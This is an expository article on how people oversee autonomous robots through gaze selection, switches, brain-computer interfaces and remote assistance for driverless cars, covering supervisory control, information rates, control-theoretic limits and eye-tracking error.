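# Human oversight of autonomous robots through gaze selection and other low-bandwidth inputs

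## Directing a robot by choosing its target

The users of some robots only choose a target, by looking at an object, pressing a button or producing a brain signal. The robot then plans and carries out the movement. Engineers have built arms like this for assistive use and for use in space. Driverless cars that send questions to remote staff work in much the same way.

A man who cannot move his arms might use a robot arm mounted on his wheelchair to get a drink. He looks at a cup on the table, between a vase and a sugar bowl. An eye tracker estimates where he is looking, software matches that point to an object, and a screen in front of him outlines the cup. After checking that the system has selected the right object, he presses a switch with the side of his head, and the arm grasps the cup and brings it to him. He watches throughout because the gripper may tip the cup or hit the vase, and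 he needs a way to stop or redirect the arm if that happens.

The look is a *selection*, the act of indicating a target to the system. The press of the switch is a *confirmation*, a second, deliberate act that authorises the robot to act on the selection. The robot then executes the action while the man watches. Anything he does to change what the arm is doing or about to do is a *correction*, whether he stops the arm, vetoes the plan, picks a new target or nudges the movement.

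*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence for an arm that collects rocks on a simulated Moon, and compares this design with a joystick. The operator selects a rock by looking at it, and the headset covers the rock with a coloured mask. The arm moves only after the operator presses a button to confirm and the mask changes colour. Once the gripper holds the rock, the operator repeats the cycle to choose where to put it down. Moving one rock therefore takes two selections and two confirmations, and the operator provides no other input unless something goes wrong.

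### Who decides what

Three terms describe how a person and a robot can divide such a job. In *teleoperation*, the person continuously controls the robot's movement from a distance, for example with a joystick. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* describes an astronaut who controlled a distant robot arm by moving a hand strapped into a force-feedback device, which let the astronaut feel when the arm touched the ground or a rock. The astronaut decided what to pick up, what route the arm should take, and when to close the gripper.

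In *shared control*, the person and the robot both contribute to the movement as it happens. The man in the wheelchair might push the arm roughly towards the cup while software steadies the path and keeps the gripper off the vase. In *supervisory control*, the person sets the goal and watches the outcome, and the robot plans and carries out the movement. The scene with the cup is supervisory control because the man decides that the arm should fetch this cup and the software decides how to do it.

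The boundaries between these types of control are not sharp, and research communities use the terms differently. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, treats direct control and supervisory control as the two ends of a spectrum. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, apply the term "shared control" to systems in which the user picks an object and the robot automates the rest, which is supervisory control by the definitions above. Oversight depends on how decisions are divided between the user and the robot, whatever term a paper uses.

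### Where supervisory control came from

Teleoperation came first. In the 1940s, R. C. Goertz developed pairs of arms for handling radioactive material at the Argonne laboratory in the United States. An operator outside a shielded cell moved one arm, and a linkage made the other arm, inside the cell, copy the motion. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, electrical and hydraulic links soon replaced the mechanical linkage, and closed-circuit television then let the operator sit at any distance.

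Distance brought delay. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had watched how people cope with it. An operator who sees the result of each movement late makes a short move, waits for the picture to catch up, and moves again. This is accurate but slow. If a job takes *N* moves and each move costs one round-trip delay *d*, the total time is roughly

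*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *N* × *d*

where *T*₀ is the time the moves themselves take. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, put the average delay for an arm on the Moon at 2.6 seconds and the minimum for one on Mars at 188 seconds. A job of 20 moves would then cost 52 seconds of waiting on the Moon and more than an hour on Mars. Nobody can shorten *d*, so the remedy is to shrink *N* by letting each command cover more of the job.

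Their design has three loops. In the first, a computer at the remote site processes feedback from the arm and makes routine decisions without waiting for instructions from Earth. In the second, which is slower, the operator occasionally sets a subgoal, adjusts the machine's settings and, if necessary, guides the arm directly. In the third, the operator uses a local computer model of the remote arm to predict what a command will do before the real picture arrives.

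Choosing a target takes little input from the person but can save the machine a great deal of work. In one of Ferrell and Sheridan's examples, a gripper on a 10 by 10 grid has to move block A, and block B is in the way. A computer that considers every arrangement of the gripper and both blocks faces 2 million states. If the person first orders B out of the way and then orders A to its place, the computer has two problems of 20,000 states each. Ferrell and Sheridan also sketched commands of the form "GET (that object)", in which the operator types the verb and specifies the object by moving a controller. With a gaze interface, the operator specifies the object by looking at it.

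They also saw early signs of problems with automation. S. G. McCandlish, who worked in the same laboratory, let practised operators of a simulated gripper hand parts of the task to automatic routines. At first the operators used the routines to make the task easier and needed no fewer commands, and they did worse on the part they still had to do by hand. They did need fewer commands eventually. But when a routine had bugs, they still monitored the movement they had delegated, repeatedly calling up the display to reassure themselves that the system was working.

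Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct control to remain the quickest method where delay was short. But Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for a form of supervisory control both with a 3-second delay and with no delay. One reason to hand over the movement even without delay, according to Sheridan's later chapter, is that a machine on the spot can react to an imminent collision or a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

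### The channels, and why people use them

Picking a target for a robot takes far less input than steering it with a joystick, which requires a continuous stream of commands. A person can therefore pick targets through what is usually called a *low-bandwidth input channel*, one that carries few bits per second.

The user in the opening scene directs the robot by gaze. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues date the first eye-controlled robot arms to 2001 and note that only a few such systems have reached the market since. Buttons and switches are older and simpler, and users can work them with a hand, with the head, or by blowing or sucking on a "sip-and-puff" tube. Electrodes on the skin can pick up a muscle's electrical activity, and one system controlled this way let its user take a cup from a drawer and pour a drink. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain signals, but skull and skin blur them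 badly. Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal but require surgery.

Paralysis is the clearest reason to use such a limited input. People with late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease that destroys the nerves that drive the muscles), cerebral palsy or locked-in syndrome may be unable to use a joystick. Steering a robot arm with the eyes is possible but awkward, because the gaze moves over a flat image while the arm moves in three dimensions, so the user has to keep switching between modes. Choosing an object avoids this switching. However, these users don't always prefer more automation. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues review studies in which people rejected highly autonomous robots that made more mistakes, and others in which unpredictable behaviour weakened users' sense that they were the ones acting.

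Other users have working hands, but their hands are busy. He et al. describe an astronaut who must also watch the life-support readings, talk to the crew and confirm procedural steps. Slow or low-bandwidth connections are a third reason to choose targets instead of steering, even near Earth. The astronaut in Robohub's account had a poor video picture because the connection to the International Space Station could not carry a better one. Finally, a person who does not have to steer can attend to more than one machine. Sheridan had already pointed out that a single command station could be used to supervise many robots.

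### Remote assistance for driverless cars

The largest application of that last reason is on public roads. A driverless car steers and brakes by itself. When a situation is ambiguous to its software, the car sends a request to a person at a desk, who looks at the camera pictures and answers. The industry calls this *remote assistance*. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines it as event-driven information or advice that a remotely located human gives a driverless vehicle so that the trip can continue.

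The standard gives two examples. In one, a car cannot get past roadworks, and the remote assistant supplies a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the remote assistant sees on camera that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In both, the car still does all the driving. *Remote driving*, where a distant person steers or brakes in real time, is a separate category and amounts to teleoperation.

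Waymo, which has the best-documented service of this kind, runs it mostly as questions and answers between the car and a human agent. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that encounters traffic cones in an odd pattern and sends a request to confirm which lane they close. The agent can view live camera feeds, rewind them and see a graphic of what the car has detected. The agent can also request a particular lane or propose a path. May Mobility, a smaller operator, comes even closer to the scene with the cup, because its service includes confirmation in the strict sense. Its reply to a Senate inquiry describes agents who suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, when a choice may fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

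One person can attend to many vehicles when the vehicles do the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The service has since grown from the six metropolitan areas Waymo reported in February to the 13 that Herger counted by September in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

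The man using the wheelchair arm starts the exchange by looking at a cup, whereas a Waymo car starts it by sending a request, and somebody else has already chosen the destination. He watches the arm throughout, but Waymo's agents do not monitor the cars; they handle a request, usually in seconds, and return to a pool to wait for the next one. He also makes the final decision before the arm moves, while Waymo's driving software can discard an agent's advice. Aurora (2026) requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

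Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The British standards body, BSI (2023), no longer requires an event to trigger remote assistance, and its definition also includes advice to passengers and other road users. But the definition excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention, so it does not cover preventing an imminent crash.

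### What oversight requires

A working definition of oversight is the power to choose what a robot does, refuse what it proposes, stop it and redirect it, with enough knowledge to use that power. Lawmakers have their own definitions. A person can have the power or the knowledge without the other. A remote assistant may be able to stop a car but have only an outdated picture of the street. A man in a wheelchair may see that his robot is tipping a cup but be unable to stop it, because his only switch signals "yes".

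In He and colleagues' design, the operator chooses the target, decides whether each action starts, and monitors the rest. Being able to stop or redirect the arm once it is moving also matters, even if the robot makes no mistakes, because people change their minds.

A narrow channel is no objection in itself, since a stop command needs only one bit. The argument that a person can oversee a robot through such a channel has five premises:

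1. The system reads the person's choice correctly.
2. When it misreads the choice, the person catches the misreading before the robot moves.
3. The robot does what the choice meant.
4. When it does something else, the person notices and corrects it in time.
5. All of this holds when the person is busy.

Each is a claim about how people and machines behave, and the sections that follow test them one by one against experiments and incidents.

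The premises depend on one another. An eye tracker that often picks the wrong object may be tolerable if the user reliably catches the mistake on the screen, and a clumsy arm may be tolerable if the user can stop it. Watching the robot is also the last chance to catch a misreading that the user missed at confirmation, so the fourth premise may have to make up for failures of the first three. The third premise is complicated because a glance at a cup identifies only the cup, while the user means something like "bring me that, upright, without knocking over the vase". The software has to supply the rest, just as a car that receives the answer "the cones close the left lane" still has to turn it into a path. The fifth premise matters because users will often be busy, since full hands and large fleets are among the reasons for building these systems.

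The outcome can be bad even when all five premises hold. If the man picks a cup that he believes holds water but it holds cleaning fluid, the system has registered his choice correctly and the arm has carried it out. This is a *judgement error*, unlike a *selection error*, in which the system registers a target that the person did not intend. A better eye tracker would not help, but a stop command might if he notices the smell before he drinks.

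## How much information a selection carries

A stop command needs only one bit, but it must also take effect in time, for example before a wheelchair user's cup tips. The word "bandwidth" obscures this difference between information and timing because people use it for the bits a channel carries per second, the delay before a message gets through, and the range of things the user can say.

A channel can do well on speed and badly on range of meaning, or the reverse. A head switch acts almost at once but can mean only one thing. Speech decoded from a brain implant can express far more but takes longer. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who produced text this way at an average of 56 words per minute, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Words appeared on the screen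 as he tried to speak. After he finished, the latest version of the system took a median of 1.8 seconds to settle the final text, and more than 5 seconds if the sentence had 20 words or more. A user could tell a robot arm to be careful of a vase this way, but the instruction would come too late if the vase was already falling.

Bit rates can hide such delays. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, points out in *Think Fast* that a system can record a long block of data, decode it afterwards and still report an impressive rate. In its video game demonstration, play is fluid with no added delay, clumsy with 200 milliseconds and impossible with 500.

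### Bits per selection

The *information transfer rate* is the number of bits a channel conveys per unit of time. Researchers who work on brain–computer interfaces usually compute it with a formula associated with the neurologist Jonathan Wolpaw. If the user chooses among *N* targets and the system registers the intended one with probability *P*, each selection conveys

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂ [(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

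bits. Dividing *B* by the time per selection gives the rate.

A user who selects among eight targets with 90% accuracy conveys about 2.25 bits per selection. An error-free selection would convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of eight targets. Errors reduce this by 0.75 bits, of which 0.47 comes from uncertainty about whether the system registered the right target and 0.28 from uncertainty about which of the other seven the user meant if it did not. At one selection every 2 seconds, the user sends about 1.1 bits per second.

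The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want any of the targets, that the system reads all of them equally well, that a misreading is equally likely to land on any of the wrong ones, and that each selection is independent of the last. At a kitchen table, a user may want the cup far more often than the vase, so choosing the cup conveys less information than the formula gives. But an eye tracker that misses the cup will probably register the sugar bowl next to it rather than something at the far end of the table, which leaves less doubt about what the user meant and raises the true figure. The formula is useful for comparing systems in a laboratory, but it is only a rough guide to how much information a person gives a robot at home.

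It also treats all errors alike, whether the arm picks up the wrong spoon or a cup of cleaning fluid.

### What the channels achieve

Published rates come from different tests that don't all count the same thing. Studies of hand-held devices and gaze mostly use pointing tasks, where the bits measure how hard a target is to hit. A target of width *W* at distance *D* has a difficulty of log₂(*D*/*W* + 1) bits. A target seven widths away therefore counts as 3 bits, and a person who reaches it in 0.6 seconds has a *throughput* of 5 bits per second, however many other targets are on the screen. Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026), in *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, gave 69 people such a task with a mouse and with simulated gaze, in which they still moved a mouse but software added the lag and jitter of an eye tracker.

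Tests of brain-signal interfaces more often count the options a person can choose from. Ming, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Speed Visual BCI Based on Hybrid Frequency–Phase–Space Encoding*, showed volunteers squares flickering at different frequencies. The brain's visual area responds in step with the square a person looks at, so scalp electrodes can detect which square it is. Other scalp systems are far slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that a mouse had at least ten times the throughput of the Brainfingers interface.

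The common test for implants has the user steer a cursor to the highlighted square in a grid and click. Card and colleagues' participant took this test with his implant and also with an eye tracker. The user in *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* had electrodes on the surface of the brain and worked with both a small and a large set of targets. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's figures, which are the highest for any implant user covered here.

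| Channel | Test | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Pointing | 5.17, with 1.8% errors | Dastgheib and Pourmahdian |
| Simulated gaze | Pointing | 4.73, with 19.1% errors | Dastgheib and Pourmahdian |
| Gaze, eye tracker | Grid of 14 × 14 squares | 0.80 | Card and colleagues |
| Gaze, eye tracker | Grid of 6 × 6 larger squares | 2.59 | Card and colleagues |
| Implant | Structured grid tests | 2.90 | Card and colleagues |
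| Implant | Grid of 6 × 6 larger squares | 1.67 | Card and colleagues |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | 8 targets | up to 1.13 | *Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces* |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | 255 targets | up to 4.15 | *Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces* |
| Implant, fastest users | Cursor control | over 10 | Tesla North |
| Scalp signals, flickering targets | 80 to 160 targets | 7.9 | Ming and colleagues |
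| Scalp signals, Brainfingers | Pointing | 0.3 to 0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance* |

The rates in this table are not a sound basis for ranking the channels. Card and colleagues' participant did much better with his implant than with his eyes in one test, but better with his eyes when the squares were larger. The mouse's rate is about 5 bits per second in the pointing studies and 8 to 10 in Neuralink's account. The scalp system with flickering targets appears faster than several implants, but its ten users were healthy volunteers who rested their chins on a support and could shift their gaze quickly. People with that much control of their eyes could probably use an eye tracker instead.

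The rate also depends on which steps are timed. Ming and colleagues allowed half a second for the volunteer to find and look at each target, followed by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds of flicker. If they had counted only the flicker, the average would have been 25.7 bits per second, more than three times as high. Confirming a choice also takes time. *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time* (2026), a study of augmented-reality headsets, adds 500 milliseconds for holding the gaze on a target to select it and 208 for pulling the trigger of a hand controller. With eight equally likely targets, no errors and a single eye movement of 232 milliseconds, the rate is at most 4.1 bits per second for the held gaze and 6.8 for the trigger.

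These rates can hide errors, which is their worst flaw for oversight. In Dastgheib and Pourmahdian's study, the throughput of simulated gaze was only 9% below that of the mouse, but its error rate was ten times as high. Ming and colleagues' offline tests show the same problem. A menu of 80 targets gave 7.8 bits per second at 93% accuracy, and a menu of 160 gave 7.7 at 82%. Selections from the larger menu were wrong more than twice as often, so the smaller one is preferable for controlling a robot arm.

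Choosing from a short menu can be faster than continuous control. In *Less is more*, volunteers used finger movements to generate simulated brain signals, which a decoder turned into cursor movement. They hit an average of 59 targets with a decoder that chose from a small set of options, compared with between 17 and 36 with three decoders that continuously estimated the cursor's velocity.

The grid, flicker and pointing tests also all specify which target the user should choose, so they measure how fast a person can communicate a decision someone else has made. The maximum rate may be lower when people make their own decisions. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people convey about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and moving, counting only information that changes the outcome. Jiang distinguishes between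 what an electrode can record, what software can decode, and what a person has actually chosen and confirmed. Paradromics' headline rate of over 200 bits per second measures what software can decode. The company played tones to sheep and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard, so no animal or person chose anything.

### Errors that grow by themselves

Whether 1 or 2 bits per second is enough depends on what the robot is doing. A very slow channel is enough for an arm that holds still whenever it receives no command, because nothing gets worse while the user thinks. It may be too slow once a full cup has started to tip.

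The *data-rate theorem*, a result in control theory, gives the minimum rate for such cases. To stabilise a system whose errors grow by themselves, a channel must carry information faster than the growth adds uncertainty. Suppose an error doubles every half second. After half a second, a controller that knew the error to within 1 centimetre knows it only to within 2. One bit, which tells the controller which half of the range the error is in, restores the earlier precision. Since the error doubles twice a second, the controller needs 2 bits per second to maintain its precision and more than 2 to improve it. In general, an error that grows in proportion to *e*^(λ*t*) requires more than λ/ln 2 bits per second.

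The user with eight targets sends 2.25 bits per selection, or about 1.1 bits per second. In the 2 seconds between selections, the error doubles four times, from 1 centimetre to 16, and offsetting that growth takes 4 bits. No better use of the commands can make up the difference, so the robot has to steady the cup with its own sensors and motors. Ferrell and Sheridan assigned this job to the computer at the remote site.

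Ming and colleagues' scalp system, at 7.9 bits per second, would be well above the minimum, but that wouldn't make it safe for balancing a cup. In its basic form, the theorem assumes that every bit arrives correctly, that an ideal code packs the bits, and that the system is linear, so that it can recover from an error of any size. A robot can't recover from spilling a drink. A target selection also carries the wrong information for balancing, since choosing the cup again doesn't show which way it is tipping.

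Noise does more damage than the average rate suggests. Suppose, optimistically, that every command that gets through removes the whole error, apart from a small new disturbance. If the system misses a command, the error grows sixteenfold before the next chance to correct it 2 seconds later, and its square grows 256-fold. The average squared error then stays bounded only if the chance of a miss is below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. With 10% of commands missed, it grows without limit because several misses occasionally come in a row. A fixed delay doesn't change the theorem's minimum rate, but if a person takes a second to notice a problem and respond, the error has quadrupled by then.

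So the theorem is more useful for ruling designs out than for approving them, because a person can't stabilise the robot through a channel below the minimum, and exceeding the minimum doesn't guarantee that they can.

In the 1950s, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated a related limit, which concerns the range of commands rather than their speed. Under his *law of requisite variety*, a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances that require different ones. If an action can go wrong in 16 ways, each with its own remedy, a user with 8 commands can at best reduce the possible outcomes to two, however fast they send the commands. A stop command works well wherever stopping is safe, because that one response handles many disturbances. It works badly if the gripper has already tilted the cup, because the water keeps running out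 after the robot stops.

### What the robot supplies

When a person sends little information, software has to fill in the rest. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and other engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles measured how much this can achieve. They recorded brain signals from the scalps of four people, three without impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. The paralysed man tried to move his legs, and a decoder turned the signals into the movement of a cursor or a robot arm. A second program, the copilot, estimated the user's target and helped them reach it. Sangjoon Lee, one of the engineers, explains in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that the copilot works from the surroundings, the task, the user's earlier commands and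 the decoder's current output.

In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets and stay on it for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, and the unimpaired participants at 2.1 times theirs, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

The arm task used four blocks and four crosses on a table. The user steered the arm over the table, which makes this shared control. With the copilot, a camera system located the blocks and crosses, and the arm automatically picked up or put down a block once it came within 2.54 centimetres of an available goal. In trials with a single block, the paralysed man succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three users succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it.

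He did much better in a longer task, moving all four blocks in a set order. He could not do it unaided. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he took about six and a half minutes with the copilot, and the review puts his success rate at 93%. A single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement, whereas in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again. The tasks differ in other ways, but the chance to correct mistakes probably explains part of the gap.

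He had to supply very little of the information needed to move the blocks on the table. Choosing one of four blocks and one of four crosses takes at most 4 bits, so the whole sequence required at most 16 bits in about 390 seconds, or 0.04 bits per second. He sent considerably more than that while steering, but much of it was noise.

These results come from favourable conditions. The blocks stood at least 12 centimetres apart, and the software was designed to treat only blocks and crosses as possible goals. Two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day and dropped out of the study because their scalp signals did not change clearly enough when they attempted to move their legs. They might have done better with other mental tasks, which the engineers did not try.

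*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the steering altogether. The software read a short stretch of activity from a monkey's motor cortex once, treated it as a goal, and left a simulated arm to grasp one of three cubes. The arm then used its cameras to guide itself for up to 23 seconds. It grasped the intended cube in 81% of 132 new scenes when the software passed on the full pattern of brain activity, and in 69% when it passed on only a decoded direction label. Because the software reads the brain signal only once, noise in the signal doesn't disturb the movement from moment to moment, but if the software misreads the goal at the start, the arm pursues the wrong goal to the end.

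### Whose decision the movement expresses

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who did not take part in the work, thinks the user stays in charge when the UCLA arm lowers itself over a block and closes the gripper. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, he argues that once a person's goal is known, the actions that follow are often stereotyped, so software can assist with them without taking control away. Jiang's description of ordinary movement supports this view. A person solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, while trained reflexes, the spinal cord and the shape of the cube guide the fingers, and people still regard the turn as that person's own action.

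The software has to guess the goal and can guess wrong. During some of the paralysed man's early runs, the copilot scored each block by its distance from the arm and the direction of his decoded movement, and the arm acted only on the block with the highest score. Once, it failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one. He had no separate step for accepting or refusing the copilot's guess. Jiang objects more generally that brain activity may reveal an action that a person is preparing and will then cancel, so a decoded signal becomes the person's own expression only when the person recognises and authorises it.

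Li and colleagues' experiment helps to show that a brain signal can cause a robot's movement without the movement expressing a decision to make it, a distinction that this dispute tends to blur. They swapped the brain recording for one from a trial with a different goal, left the scene unchanged, and found that the robot's behaviour changed to match. This is good evidence that the brain signal determined which cube the arm took. But the monkey had never decided anything about cubes. It had been reaching for targets in another experiment, and the researchers paired the recordings with the robot's scenes afterwards.

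Both sides are partly right, and they are mostly describing different parts of the action. The choice of object is the user's if a different choice would have sent the robot elsewhere and the user had a real chance to reject the robot's interpretation. The software determines the route, speed and grip unless the user can influence them. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users may want to control these even when the software performs better than direct brain control would.

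### "Not that way"

A menu of targets lets a user choose what the robot reaches for, but not how it moves. Suppose the man in the wheelchair has chosen the cup, and the arm starts on a path that will clip the vase. Choosing the cup again adds no information, and choosing the sugar bowl abandons the drink. He can stop the arm to save the vase, but a stop doesn't indicate what was wrong, so the software may plan the same path when he restarts it. He also can't use the menu to request a gentler grip if the gripper is about to crush a paper cup.

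Adding two such commands to a menu of eight raises the most a selection can convey from 3 bits to 3.3, which almost any system in the table can handle, so a faster channel would not solve the problem. The designer has to anticipate the objection and write software that can change the route or the grip in response. Jiang points out that richer brain interfaces can estimate speed, force and the shape of a grasp, and a user with a speech implant could say "more gently". Either would help only if the arm has a planner that can use the instruction. A user with just a target menu and a stop command can protect the vase only by leaving the cup where it is.

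## How a gaze selection is read and misread

A user who can only choose a target or stop the arm depends on the system reading each choice correctly. Gaze software starts from a camera image of the eye and has to work out where the user is looking, which object is there, whether the user meant to select it, and what the robot should do with it. A mistake at any step can send the arm to the sugar bowl instead of the cup, or leave it waiting for a command the user thinks he has given.

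### From the eye to a direction

Jacob (1991), in *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques*, describes a common type of eye tracker. A camera films the eye under infrared light and picks out the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. The two move together when the head moves but shift relative to each other when the eye turns, so software can calculate the line of gaze from their positions. The user first calibrates the tracker by looking at several points in known positions.

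The eye limits how precisely gaze can indicate a target. People see sharply only with the fovea, a small area of the retina that covers about one degree of the view, so a person can see a cup clearly without looking at its exact middle. The eye also keeps making small movements, generally of less than a degree, even when the person's gaze feels steady to them. A better camera could track these movements more closely but would not show which point the person had in mind.

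Jacob's tracker was usually accurate to within two degrees and sometimes to within one. Some current headsets do no better. *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) tested the trackers in three virtual-reality headsets on 30 students, who rested their heads on a support and looked at targets up to 25 degrees to either side. The median participant's average error was 1.04° with the Meta Quest Pro, 1.50° with the HTC Vive Pro Eye and 2.41° with the HTC Vive Focus Vision. The Pro Eye's error rose by 0.70° in a later round with a darker background, but the test could not separate the effect of darkness from that of elapsed time.

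Some people had much larger errors. For a participant at the 95th percentile, one look in 20 was off by at least 6.7° to 8.4°, depending on the headset.

The trackers also lost track of the eye without reporting it. When participants closed their eyes on instruction, the Quest Pro marked every reading as valid while the reported gaze moved by 9.74°. Its data also paused for up to 6 seconds. Software that relies on the "valid" label could mistake a long blink for a look at something else.

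### From a direction to an object

An angular error grows with distance. At a distance *D*, an error of θ puts the estimated gaze off target by

*D* × tan θ

which is about 1.7 centimetres for one degree at 1 metre. The table applies this to some of the errors above and to the rated accuracy of a pair of eye-tracking glasses.

| Gaze error | Source of the figure | Offset at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
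| 0.6° | Rated accuracy of the glasses that Fischer-Janzen and colleagues used | 1.0 cm |
| 1.04° | Median participant, most accurate headset | 1.8 cm |
| 2.41° | Median participant, least accurate headset | 4.2 cm |
| 6.7° | 95th percentile, most accurate headset | 11.8 cm |
| 8.4° | 95th percentile, least accurate headset | 14.7 cm |

If the centres of the cup and the sugar bowl are 8 centimetres apart and the software selects whichever centre is nearer to the estimated gaze, an error of more than 4 centimetres towards the sugar bowl selects the wrong object. For two objects whose centres are a distance *s* apart, the software selects the right one only if the error towards the neighbour is below arctan(*s*/2*D*). For the cup and the sugar bowl, this limit is 2.3° at 1 metre and 1.1° at 2 metres. A typical error with the least accurate headset is enough to confuse them at 1 metre if it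 is towards the wrong object.

An object with no neighbours can still be too small to select reliably by gaze. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues observed this in a *Wizard of Oz* study, where a hidden experimenter stands in for software not yet built. Twenty-four people without motor impairments wore eye-tracking glasses and looked at objects such as a bottle, a fork and a piece of food. The experimenter watched their gaze on a screen behind them and started a pre-programmed movement of a robot arm.

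The glasses' rated accuracy of 0.6° corresponds to 9.3 millimetres at the limit of the arm's 89-centimetre reach. All the objects were larger than that, so Fischer-Janzen and colleagues assumed that a working prototype could identify the chosen object. But when someone looks at the middle of an object, an error of more than half its width puts the recorded gaze outside it, so by this calculation anything narrower than about 1.9 centimetres could be missed. In roughly the last second before the arm moved, the recorded gaze missed the object in 22 of 89 selections. It never missed the bottle or the cup, but it missed the fork in 5 of 9 selections and the food in 7 of 11.

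Position contributed as well as size. The food lay closest to the participants, who tended to turn their heads to look sideways but lower only their eyes to look down. Their gaze at the food therefore fell near the edge of the glasses' range, where the readings scattered more. The problem is probably worse for a user who cannot turn his head, because it would also affect objects to his left and right.

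A robot with its own camera adds another source of error, since it sees the table from a different place than the user does. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMMA, a gaze-controlled arm built at the University of California, Los Angeles. GAMMA uses printed markers to transfer the gaze from the camera in the user's glasses to the robot's camera. The glasses measure the direction of the gaze reliably but not its distance, so one gaze can match many points in the robot's image. Tay and colleagues therefore asked users to stay close to the robot's camera, so that both had nearly the same view.

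### How the lunar arm finds its rock

The lunar arm interface by He and colleagues shows what designers can do about errors of this size. The headset reports the eye's position, *o*, and the gaze direction, *d*. The software follows the line *o* + λ*d*, where λ is the distance from the eye, until it meets something in the simulated scene.

The software then checks whether the operator could want that object at this stage of the task. While the gripper is empty, the only valid targets are rocks still on the ground. Once it holds a rock, the only valid targets are places to put the rock down. If the gaze lands on bare ground within 1° of the edge of a single target, the software selects that target anyway. If two or more targets are that close, the operator has to look directly at one of them. When the tracker briefly loses track of the eye, the software uses the last valid reading from the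 previous 100 milliseconds. The coloured mask then shows the operator which rock the software has picked.

At a viewing distance of 1 metre, the tolerance extends a rock's selectable area by 1.7 centimetres on every side. These margins overlap when two rocks are less than 3.5 centimetres apart, and switching the tolerance off there prevents an arbitrary selection between them. Switching it off doesn't help if the estimated gaze falls on the wrong rock, because the software treats any direct hit as the operator's choice. The tolerance therefore reduces missed selections much more than wrong ones.

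The 100-millisecond buffer covers about two readings at the rate He and colleagues used. That is long enough to cover a brief dropout in the signal but far too short for a pause like the Quest Pro's. The buffer would also not help if a headset marked readings from closed eyes as valid, because nothing would trigger it. He and colleagues used a different headset, which may not have these faults.

When the operator selects a rock, a small gaze error doesn't matter once the software has identified the rock, because the software then looks up its exact position. When the operator chooses where to put the rock down, the target is the point where the line of gaze meets the platform, so any gaze error shifts where the rock goes.

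He and colleagues report no rate of selection errors, so their experiment does not show how often the interface picked the wrong rock. The simulator also supplied the identity and position of every rock, which a real arm would have to work out from camera images. They chose this set-up so that errors in object recognition would not affect their study of how the operator and robot divide the work. Their results for the whole task, which a later section covers, are therefore weak evidence that such a system reads the operator's choices correctly.

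### Looking without choosing

Even a perfect tracker can show only that a user is looking at a vase, not why. He may want the robot arm to fetch it, be wondering whether the flowers need water, or be checking that the arm will not hit it. Jacob called this ambiguity the *Midas-touch problem*, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. A gaze interface is pleasant at first because it responds as soon as the user looks at something, but before long the user cannot look anywhere without giving a command. Jacob considered looks meant as commands "impossible to distinguish in general" from other looks, and instead sought solutions to particular cases.

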